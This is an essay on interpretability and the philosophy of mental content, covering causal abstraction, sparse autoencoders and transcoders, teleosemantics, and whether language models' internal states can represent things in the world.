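The cosines are at least functions of the input. The post that separated the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis from the strong one mentions the counter in a loop, a variable that is further removed from anything outside the program. Suppose a program finds a square root by starting from a guess and improving it five times. The counter runs from 1 to 5 whatever the number is, so it carries no information about the input or the answer, and only someone who understands the program can say what the counter is for.

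A counter has a vehicle and a use, but it doesn't represent anything in the world. Changing it from 2 to 4 would make the program stop early and return a less accurate root, which makes sense only if you know about the loop. The post argues that if a model performs multi-step calculations, it would be surprising if every intermediate result had a meaning in terms of the text, though the post doesn't report such a counter in a language model. The usual way of labelling SAE units would work badly for such variables.

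### Rules that no state stands for

A network may also follow a rule without having a variable for it. The same post takes this argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that there is "no computation without representation" in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. A chess player looking for a legal move probably has some inner representation of the board, but choosing a move on that board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If the player solved it by consulting an inner statement of the rules, something would have to apply that statement, and so on. The explanation eventually has to end with a mechanism that produces legal moves without consulting such a statement. Dennett calls what this mechanism embodies a *tacit* representation.

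Hinton's family-tree network may be an example. It follows the rule that aunts are women, and one of its units encodes the sex of person 2. But the rule probably lies in the weight from "has-aunt" to that unit and in the weights that lead on from it. No activation stands for the rule, so one would have to change the weights to switch it off.

The post also discusses AlphaZero, which plays chess using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. If AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave that move a better expected result, its state includes the decision, but the reasons may not be in any single place. Similarly, animals behave in ways that tend to increase their number of descendants, but few represent that goal.

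One could reply that a system represents only what it represents explicitly, so bacteria have no goals, but this relabels their behavior without changing it. Dennett's regress shows that some of a system's knowledge must be tacit, though not how much, so a language model might still have an explicit variable for nearly everything researchers care about. However, some variables, such as a loop counter, have no notable content, and the rule about aunts may be knowledge that no variable encodes. In that case, even a complete list of the network's variables would omit the rule.

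### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

A layer may not have a single list of variables, even when all of them are explicit and have familiar contents. A post on LessWrong describes a hypothetical language model that represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional part of its activation space. The fifty dimensions are attributes such as size, furriness and length of tail, and the direction for each animal is a mixture of them. Some circuits read the direction for elephants to look up facts about elephants. Others read the direction for furriness, for example to predict that someone with an allergy will have trouble, or the direction for size, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The model therefore uses both the animals and the attributes as variables.

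A sparse autoencoder can't return both lists with the right strengths. Suppose that there are just two attributes, big and furry, at right angles, and that the direction for bears is $(0.71, 0.71)$. When the text mentions a bear, we can write the activation in two ways:

$$x = 1 \cdot \text{bear} \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = 0.71 \cdot \text{big} + 0.71 \cdot \text{furry}.$$

The list of animals and the list of attributes each sum to $x$, so a dictionary containing both sums to $2x$. Halving all the strengths fixes the sum, but then the dictionary gives "bear" a strength of 0.5, while the circuit for facts about bears reads a strength of 1. Choosing one list doesn't work either. If the dictionary contains only animals, the circuit that reads size appears to depend on a thousand units, and if it contains only attributes, the circuit that stores facts about elephants appears to depend on fifty.

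Several commenters objected that "elephant" is not a feature here. They argued that if an elephant is just a sum of attributes, the attributes are the basic units, and the model can't represent a tiny, furry, pink elephant differently from a rabbit with the same attributes. A real elephant feature would need its own direction, which stays the same whatever the elephant looks like.

The example's author replied that you can also describe any network in terms of its neurons, but that doesn't make neurons the right units for understanding it. If a circuit specifically reads the elephant direction, a description that omits that direction will miss the circuit. The model can also add "tiny" to "elephant" and the elephant circuits will still respond, although the reading for "tiny" now includes a contribution from the elephant's usual size.

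Another commenter imagined training the model further on how many points animals' names score in Scrabble. The new circuits might read "grey, big and high-scoring" while the old ones still read "grey and big", so no single elephant direction would work for both sets of circuits. The author accepted this but thought it could happen in any model, and that a good method should show two slightly different directions.

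If features are the variables that circuits read, the author seems to be right that "elephant" is one of them. The commenters use a stricter notion, which also requires features to be able to vary independently. Nobody has shown that language models store animals in this way, and the author only guesses that such cases are common. But the example is consistent with the strong linear representation hypothesis, since every variable in it has a direction, so the hypothesis doesn't guarantee a dictionary whose strengths are the network's variables.

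### Swapping states to test an algorithm

So far we have assumed that someone can find out which algorithm a network runs. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when it is true that a network runs a given algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that in one sense we already know every low-level cause of a network's behaviour, because we have all its weights, but that people can't understand the network at that level. They want to know when a simple algorithm describes the network faithfully and not just plausibly.

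Roughly, the algorithm is faithful if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. We suspect that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$, and that a certain direction in one of its layers holds $S$. We can test this with an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as $(1, 2, 3)$, for which it answers 6.
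2. Run it on a source input, such as $(4, 5, 9)$, and record the reading along the direction.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the reading along the direction with the recorded one.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

In the algorithm, the swap changes $S$ from 3 to 9, so the answer becomes $9 + 3 = 12$. The network might give several answers:

| Network's answer after the swap | What the swapped state probably holds |
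|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 12 | $a + b$ |
| 15 | $b + c$ |
| 18 | The whole sum |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The variable may not lie along a single neuron or a direction known in advance. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function $\phi$ that turns the layer's activation into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and use $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into an activation. Usually $\phi$ is linear, often a rotation, and is trained to maximize the accuracy.

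This makes the definition of a feature as a variable much more exact. A feature is whatever part of the activation, after the alignment map, plays the role of a variable in a faithful algorithm. It therefore has both a vehicle and a use. The definition also allows a kind of error, since if the network holds 8 for $S$ when $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 5, that value is a mistake by the algorithm's standard. But a more complicated algorithm could include the mistake, so whether it counts as an error depends on which algorithm we treat as the standard. The test also doesn't determine what the numbers are about, because the same swaps would succeed whether the network was adding ages, prices or numbers of dogs.

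### When any network matches any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers and that those layers can lead to every possible answer.

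We should expect something like this because an activation that differs for every input identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. For the input $(4, 5, 9)$, the map can look up $a + b = 9$ and write that into one of the new numbers. After a swap, the inverse map can look up an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. A network that really adds $a$ and $b$ first could therefore also pass the test for adding $b$ and $c$ first.

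Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "After Ana and Ben arrived, Ben gave the keys to", where the right answer is Ana. They trained nonlinear alignment maps to match Pythia language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task, and the accuracy reached 100%. They also obtained close matches with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. In another task, about whether pairs of items are equal, earlier work had found that the first layer was easier to match to the algorithms than later layers. This difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

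Linear maps don't have this problem, but they can miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The claim that a network runs a certain algorithm therefore rests partly on an assumption about how networks store information, and the test alone can't check it.

The dilemma may be less severe than it sounds. A neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum, so it can't use a lookup table to read the activation. If researchers need a very complicated map to find a variable, there is some reason to doubt that the next layer can find it. Sutter and colleagues also report that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models trained, which suggests that the map's simplicity reveals something about what the model has learned. But neither point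 sets a limit on how complicated the map can be, because several layers together can decode what a single layer can't. Without such a limit, the definition of features as variables fails the requirement not to count everything as a feature, just as the definition based on arbitrary functions of the input does.

### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

A description can also name the wrong variables without using an elaborate map. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises this concern about *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. An SAE describes what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder is meant to describe how the layer computes. A transcoder may reproduce the layer's outputs very accurately on the training data while using a different mechanism.

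In Olah's example, the true layer replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random lists found these neurons. Olah then repeated one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, in the data. When it made up 5% of the inputs, the transcoder learned an additional unit that responded to this list and produced it as output. The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$ in this way because it takes one active unit instead of three. The layer itself processes $p$ like any other input, so the additional unit corresponds to nothing in the layer's mechanism.

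On the repeated list, the two mechanisms give the same output, and they differ only when the input changes. Suppose that the memorising unit adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result into all three places of the output:

| Input (first three numbers) | True layer | Memorising unit alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.7, 1, 1) | (0.7, 1, 1) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |

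Changing the first number affects only the first output in the true layer, but all three outputs in the substitute. The *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so it differs between the two mechanisms even at $p$. Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training for any difference between its Jacobian and the layer's. The penalty removed the memorising unit, but the units for the three numbers were still slightly distorted.

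Olah describes these results as preliminary, and the remedy has limits. A transcoder can learn units with large weights that are barely active, which changes its Jacobian with little penalty. In a network with superposition, Olah doesn't expect a good transcoder to match the Jacobian exactly, because each neuron is also used for properties that are irrelevant to the current input. Still, the example shows that a unit can have a clear meaning and predict a layer's output accurately without being one of the layer's variables. Such a unit is worse than the units for blue squares, which at least combine directions the layer has.

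### Looking for variables in the weights

One proposal, from the source of the animals example, is to start from the weights instead of the activations. If we could split a network's weights into simple circuits, we could see which directions each circuit reads and writes, and count those directions as features. One method of this kind, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, aims to split the weights into pieces that add up to the original. Each piece should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

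Suppose that a layer's weights store two facts, that elephants are afraid of mice and that furry animals cause allergies. If $e$ and $f$ are the directions for "elephant" and "furry", and $m$ and $g$ are the directions that later layers read as "afraid of mice" and "allergy", the matrix of weights could be

$$W = m\,e^\top + g\,f^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wx = (e \cdot x)\,m + (f \cdot x)\,g.$$

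The first piece reads the variable "elephant" and the second reads the variable "furry", so this method could find both, although the elephant direction is itself a mixture that includes furriness. Researchers using it would not have to choose between a dictionary of animals and a dictionary of attributes.

But requiring the pieces to add up to the weights doesn't determine what they are, since the same matrix is also

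$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(m+g)(e+f)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-g)(e-f)^\top.$$

These pieces read "elephant + furry" and "elephant − furry", which are mixtures like "cat + car". The preference for using few pieces per input can rule them out if the model often needs only one of the two facts. But the same kind of preference leads sparse autoencoders to units for blue squares, so it could lead to the wrong pieces here too.

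Olah gives another reason to handle weights carefully. Individual weights are partly arbitrary, because reordering a network's neurons, or doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it, doesn't change any output. Products such as $m\,e^\top$ are less arbitrary, because the doubling and the halving cancel. In the discussion of the animals, a supporter of parameter decomposition called it a different and underrated bet, but was unsure whether it would work.

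### From memorised cases to primitives

The Alignment Forum post about red and blue cubes and eggs concludes that we shouldn't expect one right answer to what the features are. It proposes a spectrum of answers. At one end, each feature is a single memorised input, such as one of the twenty pictures used to examine the network. Further along, each feature stands for a group of inputs that the network treats alike, such as the red cubes. At the other end, the features are the variables that the network really uses, such as redness and cubeness. To the author's knowledge, such variables have definitely been found only in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, like modular addition.

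The author argues that the other parts of the spectrum are also useful. Software testers often divide inputs into groups that a program should treat the same way, then test one case from each group. If researchers can show that a network treats all red cubes alike, they can test it similarly without knowing its variables. A list of memorised cases may sometimes even be the correct description. A language model that gives celebrities' birth dates has probably memorised them, since no rule connects a name with a date.

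These descriptions still differ in what they predict. Suppose the network sees a red ball for the first time. A description in terms of redness and cubeness predicts at least a high reading for red, while a description in terms of four kinds of object doesn't cover the ball. The author accepts that algorithms built from different features will probably generalise differently. That is a reason to prefer the network's own variables for predicting how it will behave on new inputs, even if a coarser description is enough for testing it on familiar ones.

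A network can also move along the spectrum as it trains. For about the first 1,400 passes through its training data, the modular addition network memorised the pairs it had seen. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the circles, and its answers on those pairs depended increasingly on the circles. The pressure towards small weights then removed most of what it had memorised. After 5,000 passes, a list of memorised sums and an account in terms of cosines would each have described part of the network's computation.

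## What decides which property a network state represents

Even a complete account of a network's algorithm doesn't settle what its variables represent, such as whether the numbers it adds are ages or prices. Philosophers have long faced this problem with brains and have proposed several *theories of content*, which try to identify which facts make a state represent one property rather than another. Most of these theories start with correlation and add something to it, because the same state can correlate with many properties.

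### The horse in poor light

Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active whenever they see a dog. The simplest theory is that the state represents dogs because dogs cause it. Landau and Keren recount two objections that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. First, the dog is only one link in a causal chain, and the pattern of light it reflects and the image this light forms on the retina cause the state too. Second, a horse in poor light might trigger the same state. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and the person has mistaken the horse for one. But the state correlates better with "dog or horse in poor light", and if it means that, the person made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the logicians' term for a statement with "or". The neuron for cats and cars raised the same problem, since it makes no errors if it represents everything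 that makes it fire.

An early theory by Fred Dretske had no room for error at all. In 1981 he proposed that a state $R$ carries the information that $S$ is the case only if $P(S \mid R) = 1$, so that $S$ is certain given the state. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, point out that hardly anything in nature is so reliable, and that a state which occurs only when its content is true can never misrepresent. More recent theories compare probabilities instead. In a version by Marius Usher, $R$ represents dogs if two conditions hold:

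$$P(R \mid \text{dog}) > P(R \mid \text{anything else}), \qquad P(\text{dog} \mid R) > P(\text{dog} \mid \text{any other state}).$$

A horse can now trigger $R$ by mistake, as long as dogs trigger it more reliably.

Artiga and Sebastián object that this allows only some kinds of error. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose a predator has a state that stops it from attacking bees. The state has a 60% chance of occurring when the predator sees either insect, and 40% of these insects are bees. Then droneflies trigger 60% of the state's occurrences, and bees don't trigger it more reliably than droneflies do, so on Usher's theory it can't represent bees. But if it represented droneflies, we couldn't explain why the predator avoids a harmless meal. Artiga and Sebastián also find it odd that content should depend on how common things are, since killing some bees could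 then change what an animal's state represents.

### Bits about dogs and cues

The causal chain causes a separate difficulty, the *distality problem*: what makes a state represent the distal dog and not something closer to the system, such as light or pixels? One might hope that the state simply carries more information about the dog. The usual measure is *mutual information*, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

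$$I(R; X) = H(R) - H(R \mid X).$$

Here $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about whether the state is active, and $H(R \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know $X$. For a question whose answer is yes with probability $p$ and otherwise no, the uncertainty in bits is $-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 when $p = 1/2$.

Suppose that half of all pictures show a dog, which is equally likely to face the camera, showing only its snout, or face away, showing only its tail. A state in the network that fires if there is a snout or a tail fires in exactly the pictures with a dog, so it carries 1 bit about the dog. A quarter of the pictures show a snout, and the state is always active in those. In the other three quarters it is active one time in three, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.92 bits about whether it is active. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.75 \times 0.92 = 0.69$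 bits, so the state carries only $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$ bits about snouts, and the same about tails.

Of the properties compared so far, the state carries the most information about the dog. But the snout and the tail together determine exactly when the state fires, so it also carries 1 bit about the pair. The last column of the table adds some error by assuming that one in ten pictures without a dog shows a stuffed toy, from the front or the back, and that the state fires at it. The state then carries less information about the dog than about the pair.

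| Information that the state carries about | Without toys | With toys |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a dog | 1.00 bit | 0.76 bits |
| Whether there is a snout (or whether there is a tail) | 0.31 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Both cues together | 1.00 bit | 0.99 bits |
| Whether there is a dog or a toy | 1.00 bit | 0.99 bits |

If a state responds to dogs only through certain cues, it can't carry more information about dogs than about all those cues together (the *data processing inequality*). So the tie in the first column is the best possible result for "dog". The last row shows the disjunction problem again, since the state carries more information about "dog or toy" than about "dog".

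Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a theory of this kind and argues that neuroscientists already rely on it without stating it. On this theory, a state represents the item with which it has the most mutual information, subject to two restrictions. First, the item must be one that could help to explain something the system can do, such as recognising faces. Second, differences in the state count only if later parts of the system can detect them. For example, if the next neuron responds to every second spike, the spikes in between don't count. The second restriction is a reason for caution about probes, which may extract information that the next layer can't detect.

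In the first column, Heemskerk would accept the tie. If several items share the maximum, they all belong to the state's "content profile", and its content is indeterminate among them. In the second column, the restriction on candidates matters more. To explain how a system recognises dogs, we need items in the world, so we can leave out the cues. The dog then scores 0.76 bits, far more than the toy's 0.04. But "dog or toy" is also an item in the world, and it scores higher than either. Heemskerk leaves for future work the question of whether such combinations will always score highest.

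He also replies to the distality problem by arguing that the data processing inequality probably doesn't apply to brains. The inequality assumes a chain in which each step depends only on the one before, whereas the brain adds stored information at many points and sends signals back from later regions to earlier ones. Even if this reply works for brains, it doesn't work for an ordinary image classifier. The classifier's weights contain information from training, but they are the same for every picture, so the activation depends on the scene only through the pixels. The activation therefore never carries more information about dogs than about pixels, and if it represents dogs, something other than information must explain why.

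Artiga and Sebastián expect that functions could explain why a state represents one property rather than another. A state's function may be to represent something distal, even if the state correlates best with something proximal. They add that if functions can explain this, it is no longer obvious what the amount of information contributes.

### What a state is for

A heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. *Teleological* theories of content, also known as *teleosemantics*, explain error in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes them as theories on which content depends at least partly on functions, in the biologist's sense of the word. On the versions by Ruth Millikan and by Dretske in his later work, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of enabling the system to respond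 to. A state gets this function from its history. The predator has its state because that state kept earlier predators away from bees, so it represents bees even if droneflies now set it off most of the time. A state set off by a horse in poor light is a mistake for the same reason, however often this happens.

The best-known objection to such theories is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact copy of a living person. Swampman behaves as the person would and has the same brain processes, but he has no history. If functions come from history, his states have no functions and represent nothing, even though he seems to recognise the person's friends.

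Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. On his theory, however, functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution, so Swampman's states begin to acquire content as he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises some of his behaviour. Heemskerk avoids the problem by defining a part's function as what it currently contributes to something the system can do, regardless of history. The drawback is that one part may have several functions. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex help to detect both the orientation of lines and contrast, and Heemskerk accepts that they may have both contents.

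Swampman is less of a problem for the claim that trained networks' states have content, because these networks have a history. So does a copy of their weights, which exists because the original was trained. But if Shea is right, researchers can't determine what a network represents from its weights alone. If a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained dog classifier, it would pass every test on its activations that the classifier passes, but its states would represent nothing until it had been used and corrected.

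The other main objection is that history may not determine a single content. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. These have usually been flies, and flies have usually been food, so the state that triggers the snap could represent any of the three. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's theory to narrow this down by asking which property explains why the behaviour persisted. It persisted because the things frogs caught were flies, or were nutritious, and not because they were small and dark, so a frog that catches a plastic pellet has failed. This answers the distality problem well, since it selects something in the world even though the state correlates better with the image on the frog's retina. It doesn't decide between "fly" and "food", and Williams leaves that choice open when he describes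 the case. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that a teleological theory can resolve the remaining indeterminacy in a principled way.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects more generally that teleosemantics and its rivals assume a system that already has representations. They may explain which content a state has, but they don't explain how a physical system first comes to have representations. Artiga and Sebastián think that purely informational theories have a similar gap. Almost everything carries information about its causes, so these theories count far too much as a feature unless they add something else, perhaps functions, to determine which states are representations.

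### Maps that fit too many territories

A map represents a city because the distances between its dots match the distances between places. On *structural correspondence* theories, some states represent in the same way. Suppose that we can pair each internal state $a$ with an external thing $m(a)$ so that a relation $r$ inside the system matches a relation $s$ outside it:

$$r(a, b) \iff s\big(m(a), m(b)\big).$$

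The standard example is a rat's *place cells*, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other, so the connections between cells match the layout of the surroundings. In several models of route planning, activity passes through this network to find a short path before the rat moves.

But such matches are easy to find. A circle of activations that matches the seven weekdays also matches the seven notes from A to G. If a match were enough for representation, the activations would represent both.

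The usual reply is that the system must *exploit* the match. Williams, who again follows Shea, divides this into two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and the match with the external relation must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but they fail the first condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. Distances between a frog's brain states might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between its states, the match would fail the second condition because it would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

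Williams gives an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as an example of possible evidence for the first condition. When a language model had to name the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to the activation, which changed the model's likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries. This often moved the model towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that the model's answers depend on a relation between activations and not just on each activation separately. Harding's criteria for representation in language models also include this kind of use.

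The second condition is harder to test. Abdou and colleagues found that language models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours, so that words for similar colours have similar activations. But words for similar colours also tend to occur in similar sentences. Williams points out that a model might use only the match with word statistics, in which case the match with colours would be a side effect. This is another example of the distality problem, with words in place of the snout and the tail.

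### A network that labels pictures

Suppose a network is trained on photographs with labels such as "dog" and "cat". If the amount of information alone decides what its states represent, they represent patterns of pixels, for the reason given above. A structural theory has the same difficulty here as it has with colours. If the activations for poodles are closer to those for terriers than to those for lorries, this could match similarities between the things photographed or between the photographs.

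Shea's theory gives a more promising answer. Training adjusts the weights according to whether the output agrees with the label, so it stabilises states that help the network produce the right label, including states that have no label of their own. Curves weren't labelled in InceptionV1's training photographs, but detecting them presumably helped it tell objects apart, so its curve detectors may have the function of detecting curves. They would then represent curves in the image, a proximal property, which seems right. A state in a later layer that helps because it responds to dog heads could represent something in the world, the dog heads themselves.

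But "dog" is not the only property that explains the training. If the people who wrote the labels had mistaken every stuffed toy for a dog, training would have strengthened the response to toys just as it strengthened the response to dogs. The network only had to agree with the labels, so one could say that the state represents "things that people label *dog*". The frog's case is different because a fly feeds the frog whatever anyone believes about flies, whereas a dog affects the network's weights only through a picture and a person's judgement. One can reply that people usually wrote "dog" because there was a dog, so dogs are also part of the explanation. This seems reasonable if the labels are accurate, but it traces the explanation back beyond the training signal, and the theory must then include a reason for stopping at the dog.

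A hard case is the classifier that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabelled pictures, in which everything labelled "cat" might be a slightly altered dog. It still did far better than guessing on ordinary photographs. None of the training pictures labelled "cat" showed a cat, so detecting cats can't directly explain why training stabilised the state that seems to represent cats when the classifier labels a cat photograph correctly. The altered pixels did come from an older classifier that had learned from real cats. Whether this indirect link is enough depends on how far back the history that gives a state its function can extend, and Shea's general idea, at least as Williams presents it, doesn't settle this.

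### A network that predicts text

Large language models learn mostly from text, so their connection to actual dogs seems even weaker. In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually takes one speaker's place. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the word with one. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

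One could try to connect the model to coconuts through two correlations, one between its states and the word "coconut" and another between the word and coconuts. Williams thinks this faces a serious difficulty, because people often talk about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, which makes the second correlation weak.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treat the question as a new version of one Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner would go from symbol to symbol without finding out what any of them refers to, and the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by rules, seemed to be in the same position. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but they too learn only which words occur together. Coelho Mollo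 and Millière separate five things that people call grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it refers to in the world, is central to the problem. They do not address whether the models understand anything.

Whether a model's states can be connected to the world may depend on its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A language model still answers "Warsaw". This answer is wrong if the model's task is to state facts, but right if its task is to predict the next token, because most people would still continue the sentence that way. These two descriptions of the same task therefore set different conditions for success, which lead to different contents for the model's states.

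To choose between them, Williams looks at how the models are trained, as Shea's theory recommends. Most of the training compares the model's prediction with the next token in a text. A false continuation counts as a success if the text contains it, so this stage stabilises a tendency to produce probable text. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Since people may prefer an answer because it is true, Williams argues that this stage supports a different description of the task. He concludes that models trained on text may represent things in the world, but that more evidence is needed to establish whether they do.

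Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident. They argue that some language models, particularly after RLHF, have the causal and historical connections to the world that referential grounding requires. They also argue that a model trained only on text may be grounded, and that adding a camera, a body or training on pictures is not enough by itself to ground a model.

The case of Kraków also raises a doubt about RLHF. If the people who compare answers haven't heard that the capital has moved, they will prefer "Warsaw" too. Like the labels on photographs, their feedback depends on the facts only through what they believe, and it reaches the model through a network that imitates their preferences. RLHF gives a better reason than next-token prediction does to count truth as part of the task, because people usually reject an answer when they discover it is false, but the strength of that reason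 depends on how often they check. A model rewarded only when its programs run correctly would be closer to the frog, because whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

Next-token training may also be more closely tied to the facts than Williams's description suggests. "Warsaw" is a probable continuation because Warsaw has long been Poland's capital and people have written about it. If an explanation can trace labels back to dogs, it is hard to see why it can't trace words back to cities. The connection is less direct and less reliable, because texts also contain fiction, lies and guesses. This suggests that the two kinds of network differ in degree, at least on theories that use functions.

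### Agreement between models

Landau and Keren argue that even if different models organise their states in the same way, this doesn't show what those states represent. Suppose that two networks each have a state that fires at dogs and at horses in poor light. We can't tell from their agreement whether both mistake the horses for dogs or both correctly detect "dog or horse in poor light". Measures of agreement compare patterns of activation, and Fodor's problem arises for any such pattern, however many networks share it. Landau and Keren therefore reject the inference from agreement to the conclusion that models are converging on the structure of reality. The same evidence fits the weaker conclusion that models trained on large collections of data develop similar useful structures.

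Landau and Keren also see a practical form of the disjunction problem in the finding by Gröger and colleagues that larger models can seem to agree more just by chance. This comparison seems misleading, because Gröger and colleagues could correct for chance agreement by shuffling the inputs, but neither shuffling nor more data would decide whether a state represents "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light". To decide that, Landau and Keren recommend looking at what the state does for the rest of the system. One would have to identify the part that carries the content, find out which later parts use it, and explain how it contributes to success or failure at a particular task. They think mechanistic interpretability could help.

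### Whether single parts of a network represent anything

All of these theories assume that a network has parts with contents of their own. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, doubts that we have good reason to believe this. He grants that a network's internal states are representations in the *functional* sense, meaning roughly that they have identifiable effects on behaviour or help to achieve some goal. He asks instead about the *relational* sense, in which a scientific model represents its target by resembling it. A fine-grained model, unlike a highly idealised one, resembles its target part by part, so we can say what most of its components stand for. In one highly idealised model, physicists simulate the flow of liquids with particles that hop between the points of a grid, and the overall flow comes out right although real liquids have no grid. Duede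 thinks that deep networks represent their targets, because their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but that we should treat them as highly idealised models.

One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a chemical compound. Its developers observed that the first hidden layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does and that later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they assumed what they needed to show, because a layer doesn't represent atoms just by transforming the numbers from the layer before. He compares such a layer to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph may preserve information about the orchard, but it represents the painting.

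This is the distality problem again, and the comparison is less persuasive on a theory that uses functions. If a forester used the photograph to count the trees, and kept it because the counts were right, we could reasonably say that it represented the orchard for that purpose. Similarly, a state in the chemistry network could represent a property of the elements if the network's success depended on the match. The first layer forms sensible groups, but that doesn't show that the network's success depends on the match.

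Duede also argues from how networks distribute information. If every unit helps to represent everything the network represents, then only the whole network represents anything, and there is no reason to expect a particular unit to have a meaning. This is a good argument against relying on units, but it is weaker against directions and planes, because a property can involve every neuron in a layer and still have its own direction. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained on five simultaneous processes are a counterexample to the strongest version of his claim, since each process had its own plane in activation space. But Shai and colleagues knew which parts to look for, and nobody has a list of the parts of photographs or ordinary text to compare with the network's.

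## Testing whether a network represents a property of the world

Some recent definitions of representation start from experiments on neural networks, and a researcher could check each condition with a probe, an intervention or a well-chosen input. Few of the philosophers who proposed theories of content had such experiments in mind.

### Definitions made for testing

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an example of a claim that needs a test for representation. Suppose the language model BERT is judging whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it incorrectly.

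Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

The pattern is the set of activations a layer produces across all the inputs of a task. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation may develop in different ways.

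In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) says that a part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating the part changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network fails at sums it could do before.

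The definition by Barez and colleagues has two similar conditions. A feature's activation must predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Both conditions concern the concept's "presence or expression", so they cover the model's output as well as its input.

According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Yetman doesn't claim that these conditions are necessary.

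| Requirement | Harding | Freiesleben | Barez and colleagues | Yetman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content in the world | Any property of the inputs | Any concept, including ones people lack | Any reusable unit of information | Anything, including aspects of the input |
| Internal vehicle | A pattern of activations | Any part of the model | A geometric structure in activation space | An internal state |
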